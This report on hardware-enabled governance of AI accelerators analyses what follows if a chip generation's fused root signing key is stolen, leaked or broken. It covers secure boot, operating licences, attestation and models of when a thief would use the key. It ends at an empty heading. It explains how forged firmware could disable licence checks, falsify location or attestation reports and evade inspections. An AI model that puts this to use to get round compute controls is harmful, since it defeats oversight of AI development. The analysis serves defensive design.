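# What follows if the fused root key of an AI chip governance regime is compromised

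## Governing AI chips through hardware, and what the root key does

Hardware-enabled governance is the use of functions in or attached to AI chips to verify or enforce rules about where those chips are and what they do. These chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Accelerators are convenient to regulate because training a leading model takes many thousands of them, working together for weeks or months, and only a handful of companies can design or manufacture them. They are also physical objects that somebody has to buy, ship, house and power, whereas anyone can copy software across a border in seconds.

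The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But these restrictions do little once the first buyer has passed a chip on. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

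Proposals for hardware-enabled governance would build rules into the chip itself. A chip might report its location, meter its computation, or stop working when its authorization expires. The owner has physical access to the chip and may have good reason to defeat these functions, so the designs rely on cryptography rather than the owner's cooperation. The cryptographic checks depend on one key pair, the root key, whose public half the manufacturer permanently fixes in the silicon.

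### From power-on to accepted firmware

Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a chip and controls how it starts and operates. It is usually stored in rewritable memory on the circuit board so that manufacturers can fix mistakes after sale. An owner with modest equipment can also rewrite that memory. The chip therefore needs a way to recognize the manufacturer's firmware, which digital signatures provide.

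To sign firmware, the manufacturer first generates a key pair, which consists of two mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private half under guard and combines it with a file to produce a signature, a short string of data that depends on every bit of the file. The public half can check whether a signature matches a file but cannot create new signatures, and nobody can feasibly work out the private half from it as long as the scheme's mathematics holds. The manufacturer can therefore put the public half in every chip it sells.

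The public key on the chip must be impossible to replace. An owner who could swap in their own key could sign any firmware they liked, and the chip would accept it. Manufacturers prevent this with fuses, microscopic links in the silicon that an electric current alters irreversibly. Because fuse space is scarce, they often store a hash of the public key, a fingerprint a few hundred bits long, instead of the key itself. The effect is the same because nobody can find a second key with the same hash.

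When a chip powers on, it first runs a small program in read-only memory, which is part of the silicon and cannot be altered after manufacture. This program fetches the firmware from the board, along with its signature and a full copy of the public key. It computes the public key's fingerprint and compares it with the one fused into the chip. If they match, it uses the key to check the firmware's signature. It then compares the firmware's version number with a counter inside the chip that can only go up. Without the counter, an owner could load an old, correctly signed release with a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. If every check succeeds, the firmware starts and may check the next layer of code in the same way. If any check fails, the chip does not boot.

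Engineers call this procedure secure boot, and they call the version check rollback protection. The details differ between products. On the H100, a companion device separate from the main processor examines the firmware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, quotes Nvidia's product brief, which lists the device's functions as "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation".

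A successful secure boot check shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not who signed it or whether the code does what a regulator would want. The regime therefore depends on no one but the authority being able to sign. The authority is whoever holds the private key for the regime, whether a manufacturer, a regulator or a group of states.

### Four governance functions and the signatures beneath them

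Location verification is the most familiar of the functions. In its timing-based form, a server at a known place sends a chip a random number and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer received within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Routing delays blur the estimate, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The timing is worthless if another machine can answer in the chip's place, so the chip has to sign the random number with a device key, a private key that no other chip has.

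The same device key supports attestation, in which a chip signs a report about its identity and the firmware it is running. In Petrie's description, the manufacturer keeps a record of every device's public key so that an outsider can tell a genuine report from a forged one. Attestation of workloads would also cover the job the chip is doing, so an inspector could compare the signed record of a training run with what the company had declared. In both cases the firmware controls what the device key signs, so the reports are reliable only if the firmware is. Only the check against the root key keeps out firmware that would falsify them.

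Firmware could also restrict a chip to connecting with a fixed set of partners or within a group below a certain size. Before opening a link, each chip would check a signed certificate from the other. Because large training runs need accelerators to exchange data at very high speed, an exported chip restricted this way would be of little use in a large training cluster, though it could still do modest work on its own or in a small group. This limit also depends on the integrity of the firmware that applies it.

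The last of the four functions is the operating licence, a signed message that allows a chip to do a limited amount of work before it needs another. It gives an authority the most direct power of the four, because the authority can stop a chip by withholding the next licence. It also depends the most plainly on signatures.

### An operating licence, step by step

Two reports of January 2024, one by Onni Aarne and colleagues and one by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, had outlined the idea and called it offline licensing. Petrie set out to specify the simplest version that a firmware update could deliver, including to chips already sold. Each licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that contains the identity number of one chip, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's sample licence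 grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last a little under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a realistic speed for a data-center chip.

Once secure boot is complete, the chip proceeds as follows.

1. It looks in its local memory for a licence that is valid and unused. The identity number must be the chip's own, the serial number must be higher than that of any licence it has used before, and the allowance must be a sensible figure (not negative, for instance). The signature must match the regulator's public key.
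2. If it finds no such licence, it sends an error message asking for one and refuses all computation until one arrives.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number in secure storage, adds the allowance to its meter, and works normally.
4. As it works, it counts the meter down. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

Clock cycles are a crude measure because they reveal nothing about what the chip is computing. Petrie chose them partly for that reason, and also because the aim was to enable or disable a chip, every accelerator can count its own cycles, and a rule about running time is easy to write into regulation. The scheme is called "offline" because the chip needs no live connection to anyone. An owner can collect the identity numbers of chips in an isolated data center, email them to the regulator, and load the licences by hand.

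Much of the design's difficulty lies in the third step. If an owner can restore the chip's memory to an earlier state, the record of used licences disappears and the owner can reuse one licence indefinitely. Ordinary flash memory does not prevent this. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these, so each licence would have to cover a longer stretch of work. A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a new request containing random data each time it starts, which the regulator would sign. Attestation can also show a regulator that a chip has used its earlier licences and that its owner is not hoarding them in case approvals stop.

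The regulator signs licences, and the chip checks them with the regulator's public key. That key is stored in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature on the firmware as a whole protects it from alteration. The chip checks that signature with the manufacturer's key, which is in the fuses, so the licence check ultimately depends on the fused key. The manufacturer can replace the regulator's key by issuing new firmware and raising the version counter. The manufacturer's key is the root key in this design because it cannot be replaced this way.

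Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, that deployment would be possible within a year, and that a more secure hardware version would take two to four years. Petrie acknowledged that these estimates were rough because so little about the chips' internals is public. Petrie also conceded that a firmware-only scheme would remain open to physical attack, though such attacks might need costly equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A stolen signing key, which Petrie lists among the threats, could be used on that many chips without the same difficulty.

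### The position in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the American bill closest to hardware-enabled governance, but it is not yet law. By July 2026 it was one of three export-control measures on their way into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Beijing objected to the move, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last person whose approval was needed, agreed to attach all three. Passage is now likely, because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal reported on 4 December that congressional leaders were expected to release the package within days.

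Until the final text appears, the best guide is the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its central passages. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad that allows reliable checks on whether someone has diverted them illegally. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic audits at the customer's site count as a mechanism. Rehman reads the listed mechanisms as alternatives from which the Commerce Department can choose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises the options as facility inspections, company attestations (assurances from a firm, not signed reports from a chip) and location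 signals that a chip sends when it comes online.

On that reading, the Act could take full effect without any chip signing anything. Enforcement will hardly depend on a root key if the department settles for audits. If it chooses location signals, enforcement will depend on a root key to the extent that officials rely on data from the chips themselves.

A stricter bill may follow. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that he intends to introduce legislation in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of accelerator Nvidia makes). According to Newsroom America, the plan would require a licence check before a chip could connect. This is close to an operating licence in Petrie's sense, and it would depend far more on signatures than anything in the present bill does.

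Industry has meanwhile taken some steps on its own. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls at the Commerce Department. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Voltgrid News found no starting date for the requirement.

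Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free and open-source. Nvidia has advertised it for viewing a worldwide fleet of GPUs in one place, monitoring their health, and verifying their integrity through cryptography (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It uses server data and communication delays to locate GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). As Nvidia describes it, the tool reports on chips but does not ration their work or switch them off.

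The H100 already has secure boot and rollback protection, cryptographic integrity checks are in use, and coarse location verification is available. Operating licences, attestation of workloads for a regulator, and governance limits on connecting chips are still proposals.

### Chips that cannot change their root key

Some chips let the manufacturer replace a root key that leaks. The manufacturer can fuse the fingerprints of several public keys into the chip, store the matching private keys in separate places, and reserve a fuse for revoking each key. If the first key leaks, the manufacturer issues an update that burns that key's fuse, and the chip then accepts only firmware signed with the next key. The H100's product brief mentions "key revocation", which may refer to a scheme like this, but that sentence does not specify which keys the device can revoke or how many times.

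Spare key slots can fail as a remedy in several ways. Earlier incidents may have used up the limited number of slots. An owner who benefits from the leak can keep the chips offline and never install the update that switches them to a spare key. Whoever took the first private key may have taken the spares from the same vault, or may be able to sign firmware that cancels the spare keys before the manufacturer can switch to them. Many designs may also have no spare slot.

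From here on, this report considers the difficult case, in which a chip's spare keys and revocation are absent, used up or ineffective. All the chips that trust the same root key make up one chip generation, and loss of the key affects all of them at once, wherever they are. This scenario is still hypothetical for AI governance because no operating-licence regime exists yet, so the people designing one can still choose how many keys to fuse.

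## What it means for a root key to be compromised

A root key is compromised when someone outside the authority gains the power to make signatures that the chips accept. A thief who copies the private half of the key has this power, and so does a mathematician who can work out the private half from the public one. A government that can force the key's guardians to sign whatever it sends them also has it, even without a copy of the key.

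Defeating a chip by physically tampering with it, or by exploiting a flaw in genuine firmware, does not count as a compromise of the root key. Tampering gives the attacker no signature that would work on another chip, and the authority can correct a firmware flaw in a new release.

### Four keys and the power each one gives

A regime with both licences and attestation would use four kinds of private key, and the consequences of losing them differ a great deal.

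| Private key | What its holder can do | What stays out of reach | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing root | Sign firmware that ignores licences, stops the meter or reports a false location | The startup code in read-only memory and, in a well-separated design, each chip's own secret | Every chip with the same fused public key |
| Licence-signing key | Issue unlimited licences | The firmware, and what it reports about itself | Every chip that checks licences against that key |
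| Key that certifies chips' identities | Pass off invented devices as genuine chips, with any report attached | The behaviour of real chips | None directly, but every report that relies on those certificates becomes doubtful |
| Secret unique to one chip | Sign reports in that chip's name from another machine | All other chips, and the firmware check on this one | One |

Only a firmware-signing or licence-signing key can be compromised in the strict sense, because the chip checks those signatures. Outside verifiers check identity certificates, and they can change which certificates they trust without changing the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traced a chain of five certificates on the H100, from the chip's attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate and checks with an Nvidia service whether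 the company has revoked anything in the chain. If someone stole a certifying key, Nvidia could revoke it and issue new certificates for the chips whose public keys it has on record.

A stolen licence-signing key is harder to deal with. In Petrie's firmware-based design, an owner with forged licences would refuse any update that replaced the regulator's public key. But the chip's firmware would still be genuine, so a regulator who asked for attestation would see that it was an old version. To make the theft harder, Petrie suggested that several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two thirds, sign each licence.

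Losing the firmware-signing key is worse because both the licence check and the reports depend on the firmware. Petrie warned that anyone with the manufacturer's private key could make modified firmware appear legitimate. They would not need to forge a licence, because the modified firmware could omit the licence check.

### Why the loss is permanent

The chip cannot distinguish a thief's signature from the authority's, so the thief has every power over the chip that the authority has. The version counter does not help, because the version number is part of the signed file and the thief can choose it.

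The manufacturer could respond with an update that adds a second public key and requires both signatures from then on. An honest owner who installs it gains some protection. But the startup code in read-only memory still checks only the old key, so anyone who can write to the board's memory can put back firmware that doesn't check for the second signature. The chip's owner can always do this. The update therefore protects only chips whose owners cooperate, and a governance regime exists mainly for owners who might not cooperate.

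The authority could also destroy its own copy of the key, but the thief would still have theirs. If the chips need regular licences, this would also stop honest owners' chips from working. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) treats deletion of the authority's keys as a separate danger because it would permanently disable the chips. The encrypted backups it recommends keeping in several places would reduce that risk, but each one could also be stolen.

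Ordinary computers already provide an example. Intel's Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware against a fingerprint fused into the hardware, and leaks in 2022, 2023 and 2025 exposed PC manufacturers' private keys. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) explains that devices remain vulnerable years after a leak because nobody can change the fused fingerprint. It contrasts this with PKfail, in which PC makers shipped products whose rewritable firmware contained test keys labelled "DO NOT TRUST". About 10% of 80,000 firmware images spanning more than ten years contained such keys, but the researchers found almost no affected firmware in 2025, the year after they publicized the problem.

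A chip may have few spare keys. The fuse map for Caliptra, an open design for the security core of data-center chips, sets aside 384 bits for the fingerprint of the manufacturer's keys and only four bits for revoking elliptic-curve keys, one of the types it supports. The CHIPS Alliance publishes both the fuse map and Caliptra's specification (2025), to which AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed.

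The way a manufacturer stores the key also affects chips that have not been made yet. Fuses are written after the silicon is made, so the manufacturer can give new chips a different key without changing the design. Petrie's off-switch proposal instead hardwires the public key into the circuit, in mask ROM. The masks are the stencils that print a chip's layers, and every chip printed from them has the same key. Petrie chose this because someone could write the wrong key into a fuse, by accident or on purpose. But after a compromise, even new chips would accept the thief's signatures until the manufacturer changed the design and made new masks. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical report on governance hardware, estimated that adding such hardware to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years, though changing a key is a much smaller revision.

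The off-switch design also shows that physical defences do little against a stolen key. It places thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each of which prevents some essential operation unless it has recently received a valid licence. Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100's area, and an attacker with laboratory tools would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. But the licence-signing key is the root key in this design, and anyone who steals it can sign licences that will be accepted by every block that checks against it. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to sign, storing keys in tamper-resistant hardware, and using separate keys for separate batches.

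### When attestation could outlive enforcement

A thief with the firmware-signing key can make a chip run altered firmware, but may not be able to hide the alteration, because some chips record what they load using a secret that the signing key does not give access to.

MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, describe a complement to secure boot called measured boot, in which each stage also takes a fingerprint of the next before running it. That fingerprint is called a measurement. A common industry standard for using it is the Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE, which *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes in simple terms. The chip has a unique secret, *s*, behind a latch that opens only at a reset. Fixed startup code measures the first piece of replaceable firmware, *f*, and computes

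*k* = *F*(*s*, *H*(*f*))

where *H* produces the fingerprint and *F* is a one-way function, easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The startup code passes *k* to the firmware and closes the latch. The firmware derives its signing keys from *k* and never sees *s*.

If a thief substitutes firmware *f*′, the signature check passes and the chip starts. The startup code now computes *k*′ = *F*(*s*, *H*(*f*′)), which is unrelated to *k*, and nobody can compute *k* from *k*′ without *s*. The altered firmware can ignore its licence and run indefinitely, so enforcement has failed. But when an inspector sends a random number and asks for a signed report, the chip cannot sign with the official firmware's key.

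The H100 similarly combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports, according to Gu and colleagues. Each report contains 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with a list of approved values.

Attestation remains trustworthy only if the stolen key gives no control over the code that protects the chip's unique secret. Caliptra's designers plan for something close to such a theft. In the CHIPS Alliance threat model for the most valuable assets, the attacker already controls all the replaceable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own. In the AI chip from the British company Graphcore described in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022), a fixed first bootloader generates the unique secret and permanently blocks other firmware from reading it, but a replaceable second bootloader handles the chip's identity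 and its attestation certificates. Derived keys change whenever the firmware changes, except for the device identity, which stays the same. If a thief's version of the second bootloader could sign with that identity, it could make a false report appear genuine. It is unclear whether attestation would remain trustworthy on Nvidia's H100, because Nvidia keeps the implementation secret and Gu and colleagues could not establish exactly which of the chip's internal processors sets up attestation.

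The manufacturer would also have to guard its keys separately. A thief who took the certifying key along with the firmware key could certify an invented chip that reports whatever the owner likes. The list of approved measurements needs its own protection too, or the thief could add the measurement of altered firmware to it. On the H100 a separate chain of certificates protects that list.

The read-only startup code must also be free of serious flaws, since any flaw in it stays in every chip sold. MacDonald and colleagues built a team of AI agents to search Caliptra and two other open-source security designs for bugs, and maintainers confirmed 64 of the agents' findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. Of these, 37 were in Caliptra's runtime firmware, which an update can repair, but the same kind of bug in the startup code would be as permanent as a stolen key.

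Even with all this in place, attestation describes a chip only at the moment someone requests a report. An owner could run official firmware for an inspection and altered firmware afterwards, and every report would be true. Frequent requests at unpredictable times would make this harder, but they wouldn't help with smuggled chips, which inspectors don't know to check. For declared chips, a missing or unexpected report would still be a warning even once the licence check was worthless.

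### How a key can be compromised

Theft is the best-documented way for a key to be compromised. In 2023 a ransomware group broke into the PC maker MSI and took 1.5 terabytes of source code, databases and private keys. The 2025 leak came from a firmware update package for Clevo laptops, which contained Boot Guard keys alongside user manuals and internal tools. Matrosov and Pagani criticize companies for storing private keys unencrypted or behind easily guessed passwords. The maker of an AI chip could protect its key much better by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key.

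An insider could get around the module's protection by using the module to sign a malicious file. Petrie mentions that an attacker could get an employee of the chipmaker to introduce a backdoor or prepare a modified version of the firmware. The attacker would then have one properly signed file, but not the ability to sign arbitrary files. If the manufacturer found out, it could raise the version counter past that file's version on the chips of cooperating owners, but other owners could go on using the file.

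A state can give orders to a company or official under its jurisdiction. This is a particular problem for an international agreement, since the other parties may have no way to learn of the order. Petrie and Aarne propose hardware that accepts an update only when enough of a set of named parties have approved it. Such a quorum helps against thieves and insiders as well as coercion, because an attacker has to succeed against several parties. But the chip itself must check for the required signatures. If it checks only the manufacturer's, anyone who can make the manufacturer sign can bypass the other approvals.

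Exploiting a mathematical weakness requires no access to the authority. The public half of the key ships with the chips, so if the signature scheme were broken, anyone could use that half to forge signatures. Requiring a quorum of signers would not prevent this if they all used the same broken scheme. A mathematical weakness also broke HDCP, the copy protection for digital video connections.

Manufacturers can introduce a weakness like this by mistake, without anyone stealing a key. Researchers at Google discovered that they could write updates that AMD processors would accept for their microcode, the code that controls a processor's lowest-level operations. Matrosov and Pagani recount that AMD had used an example key from a public standards document and kept it through at least four generations of its Zen processors.

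### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Recent findings have made the mathematical route harder to dismiss. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies consider them no immediate threat to the public and say they do not affect the post-quantum standards issued by the American standards institute NIST, a newer set of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

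The two companies did not name any algorithm or say which key lengths are at risk. They also did not disclose whether the weaknesses would let someone forge signatures or only read encrypted messages, or how much computation an attack would take. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they did not mention chips or firmware.

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people that week to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Most digital signatures in use rely on those two families of algorithms. The National Security Agency told operators of sensitive American networks to remove several cryptographic methods, including some widely used to sign software. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the agency's guidance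 does not describe those methods as broken, and that it suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where an upgrade is not yet possible. Nothing published so far shows that anyone can forge the signature on an accelerator's firmware, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

A broken signature algorithm is a more serious problem for chips than for most systems, because a chip whose read-only startup code supports only one algorithm can't switch to another in an update, as a website can. A practical break would affect every chip generation that relies on the algorithm, whichever company made the chips and however well it had guarded its key. The NSA warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement".

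Designers can prepare by not relying on a single algorithm. The main version of Petrie's off-switch uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme, but Petrie recommends adding some blocks that use other algorithms and some that use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would share 10,000 secret bits with the authority. The chip would choose 50 of them at random for each licence to reveal. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper would have seen at most half the bits. Forging a licence would then take about 2<sup>25</sup> guesses, or about a year at one guess per second. The authority would have to guard its list of secret bits as carefully as a private key.

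Newer algorithms may fail as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was affected. Requiring two signatures made with unrelated schemes is a sensible precaution, because a forger would have to break both. Caliptra's fused fingerprint already covers both an elliptic-curve key and a post-quantum one.

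### When a compromise does harm

A compromise frees chips from governance only if someone has the key or a supply of signatures, can load firmware or licences onto the chips, wants to escape the rules, and can avoid being caught by other means. These conditions may be split among people who have no contact with each other. An intelligence service could have the key but no use for a rival's accelerators, while a company with a huge data center and a strong motive to cheat might be unable to get the key.

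Loading the firmware is the easiest condition to meet, because the owner has the chips. Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, and a few dozen unlocked accelerators would be little help in training a leading model. A violator who wants to train such a model needs the key, a great many chips, and a way to hide a large data center.

A compromised key also puts honest owners at risk, even if no one wants to escape the rules. A thief with the firmware-signing key could sign hostile firmware and get it onto somebody else's chips, for instance through a corrupt supplier or by breaking into the servers that manage them. A GPU has to hold code and data unencrypted in its own memory while it works on them, as Gu and colleagues note, so firmware in control of the chip could expose a company's model. Customers who rent accelerators have particular cause for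 concern, because Nvidia's confidential computing mode relies on signature checks that are supposed to protect their data even from a hostile data-center operator who tries to replace the firmware.

Hostile firmware could also corrupt results. With the AMD flaw, an attacker could redefine any processor instruction. Matrosov and Pagani give the example of a random-number instruction that always returns 4, and say such tampering is very difficult to detect. A stolen licence-signing key doesn't create a comparable danger, because a forged licence only permits a chip to work.

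Honest owners can defend themselves by installing an update that adds a second key. They can also demand an attestation report before loading a model, and if the chip's measurements are still trustworthy, the report will reveal unfamiliar firmware. On chips with DICE-style keys, altered firmware cannot unlock data that the owner encrypted under the official version. Caliptra also lets the owner sign firmware alongside the manufacturer, so firmware signed only with the manufacturer's stolen key would not run. The owner's signature does not protect the regime, because an owner who wants to break the rules will sign the thief's firmware.

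## Silent theft compared with public leakage

Honest owners can take these precautions only if they know that someone has the key, and inspectors will believe the chips' reports until they have a reason to doubt them. The harm from a compromise therefore depends partly on who knows about it.

A compromise of the root key can be silent, public or somewhere in between. In a silent theft, only the thief knows that the key is compromised. The thief may be an intelligence service that copied the private half of the key from the manufacturer, or a company that bribed an engineer. In a public leakage, anyone can obtain the key, perhaps because a ransomware group has posted it online. A mathematical weakness that allows signatures to be forged is silent while only one laboratory knows the method, and becomes public once somebody publishes it.

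| Case | Who can use the key | What the authority sees | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent theft | The thief | Nothing unusual | Only what it does routinely |
| Private sale | The thief and the buyers | Perhaps a rumour or an informer | Investigate, and inspect likely buyers |
| Suspected theft | Possibly nobody | A break-in, with no proof that the key left the building | Inspect more, and stop relying on chips' reports alone |
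| False claim of theft | Only the authority | A boast or accusation with no valid signature behind it | Demand proof |
| Public leakage | Anyone | The key itself | Warn owners, add a second key on cooperating chips, inspect, or replace chips |

A thief with the firmware-signing key can keep it and privately sell a signed firmware file that ignores licences. That file would run on every chip in the generation, so a buyer who passed it on would cause something close to a public leakage. The seller could prevent this by including a list of chip identity numbers in the firmware and making it run only on those chips, since the buyer could not change the list without invalidating the signature. A stolen licence-signing key suits private sales even better, because the thief could sell individual licences, each of which already covers only one chip and a limited allowance.

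If someone claims to have stolen the key, the authority can test the claim by sending them a fresh random number to sign. A valid signature proves that the claimant can sign, but a refusal proves nothing, because a real thief may prefer to leave the matter in doubt. The authority can never prove that nobody has copied its key. A state that wanted to leave an agreement could exploit this by announcing that a rival had the key. An owner caught with altered firmware could also blame a hacker, and that excuse becomes much more plausible after a public leak, when anybody could have signed it.

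### Which owners would use a stolen key

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of setting, following the January 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend a great deal and don't mind being discovered. The paper uses these distinctions to decide how well chips must resist physical tampering. Tampering costs money for every chip, whereas a stolen key costs almost nothing to use on one more chip, so the fear of discovery matters more when a key is stolen.

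While the theft remains silent, owners in a minimally adversarial setting have no access to the key and would not pay for it. The likely users are the thief or a buyer the thief trusts, who would covertly run altered firmware on chips that inspectors are unlikely to examine. A government openly defying the rules would use the key if it had it, but might keep the theft secret until it was ready to break with the regime.

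A public leak lets anyone get the key without stealing it, but it doesn't remove the fear of discovery. A cloud company that would never have bribed an engineer still has contracts and export permissions to lose, so it will probably stay honest if it thinks someone may check. Covert owners who lacked the skill or money to steal the key can now use it, as can openly hostile states without a capable intelligence service. The number of new violators depends mainly on how many large owners are covert and what they believe about inspections.

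### When a thief would use the key

A thief who uses the key risks revealing the theft, so it may pay to wait for an important occasion. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this decision for anyone with a secret way into a rival's computers, which they call a resource. Their model has five quantities:

- *s*, the present stake, is what the holder would gain by using the resource now. The holder knows this year's stake but only the odds of future ones.
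- *S*, stealth, is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the holder uses it now.
- *P*, persistence, is the probability that it will still work next year if the holder does not use it.
- *w* is the discount factor. At 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today.
- *V* is the expected value of having the resource.

A holder who acts now gains *s* and has a chance *S* of keeping the resource, worth *s* + *wSV* in total. A holder who waits has only the chance *P* of keeping it, worth *wPV*. Acting is better when *s* + *wSV* > *wPV*, or

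*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

*V* depends in turn on the holder's policy. Suppose the holder acts whenever the stake reaches a threshold *T*, which happens with probability *q*, and the average stake on those occasions is *G*. Then *V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*, which gives

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. Low stealth, high persistence and rare but very large stakes all favour patience.

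For most resources *S* is well below *P*, because a victim who notices an intrusion patches the flaw or changes the key. The victim cannot do this to a fused root key, so using the key does little to shorten its life and *S* approaches *P*. When *S* equals *P*, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero and the thief should act at any positive stake.

Only a response outside the chip can keep *S* below *P*. Suppose the authority discovers a use of the key within the year with probability *d*, and a discovery leads with probability *r* to something that makes the key worthless, such as replacing the chips or inspecting data centers thoroughly. Then

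*S* = *P*(1 − *dr*)

In one case, the stake each year is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5. If the authority can revoke the key, it does so on every discovery, so *r* = 1 and *S* = 0.4. Axelrod and Iliev calculated that the best policy is worth 5.77 in this case. Acting is worthwhile when the stake exceeds 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08, so the thief does not act at stakes of 1 or 2. The other rows of the table use the same stakes and the same chance of discovery.

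| Situation | *r* | *S* | *V* | Acting pays above | Stakes at which the thief acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable key | 1 | 0.4 | 5.77 | 2.08 | 3 to 6 |
| Fused key, effective response to half of discoveries | 0.5 | 0.6 | 7.75 | 1.40 | 2 to 6 |
| Fused key, no effective response | 0 | 0.8 | 12.50 | 0 | All |

In this example, a key that nobody can revoke or replace is worth more than twice as much to a thief as a revocable one, and the thief has no reason to save it for later. Detection and response enter the formula only as the product *dr*, so an authority that detects thefts well but has no plan for responding gets no deterrence from detecting them.

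The stakes may be much more uneven than the numbers on a die, because an illicit training run could be worth far more in a crisis than in an ordinary year. If the six stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the holder of a fused key who expects no response still acts at once, but the holder of the revocable key waits for 8 or more. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a key is safe, especially where thieves expect a response. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low.

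In the model, the gain or loss from acting includes sanctions and political damage, so a state might hold back for fear of these even when *S* equals *P*. One of the paper's case studies also shows how a response can work without a technical fix. In September 2010 China, which supplied 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, halted exports during a dispute with Japan. The importing countries could not take away China's ability to do this again, so they invested in production elsewhere. Replacing compromised chips would work similarly.

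### A game in which the defender cannot move again

*FlipIt* (Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models a longer contest between a thief and a defender as a game in which two players compete for control of a resource such as a key. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which has a cost. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the fraction of time in control minus the average cost of moving. When the resource is a key, the defender moves by rotating it, which means issuing a new key and retiring the old one.

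One of their results is encouraging for ordinary systems. If the defender's moves take far fewer resources than the attacker's, the defender can move so often that the attacker's best option is to give up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls for a similar remedy, key revocation, so that stolen keys do not leave permanent vulnerabilities.

With a fused key, the authority has no more moves once the chips leave the factory. One theft lets the attacker use the key for as long as the chips are useful, so even a very expensive theft may be worthwhile, and an early theft is worth more than a late one. The game is an imperfect model because the authority can still sign after the theft, so the two sides share control. The authority can come closest to making frequent moves by changing the key in new production. If each batch has a different key, the attacker has to steal again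 for every batch, but the keys already stolen still work on the older chips.

Van Dijk and colleagues also distinguish between keys by how visible their use is. A thief can use a decryption key just by listening, which leaves no trace. To use a signing key, the thief must produce signatures, and somebody may notice one that the owner did not make.

### Two real thefts

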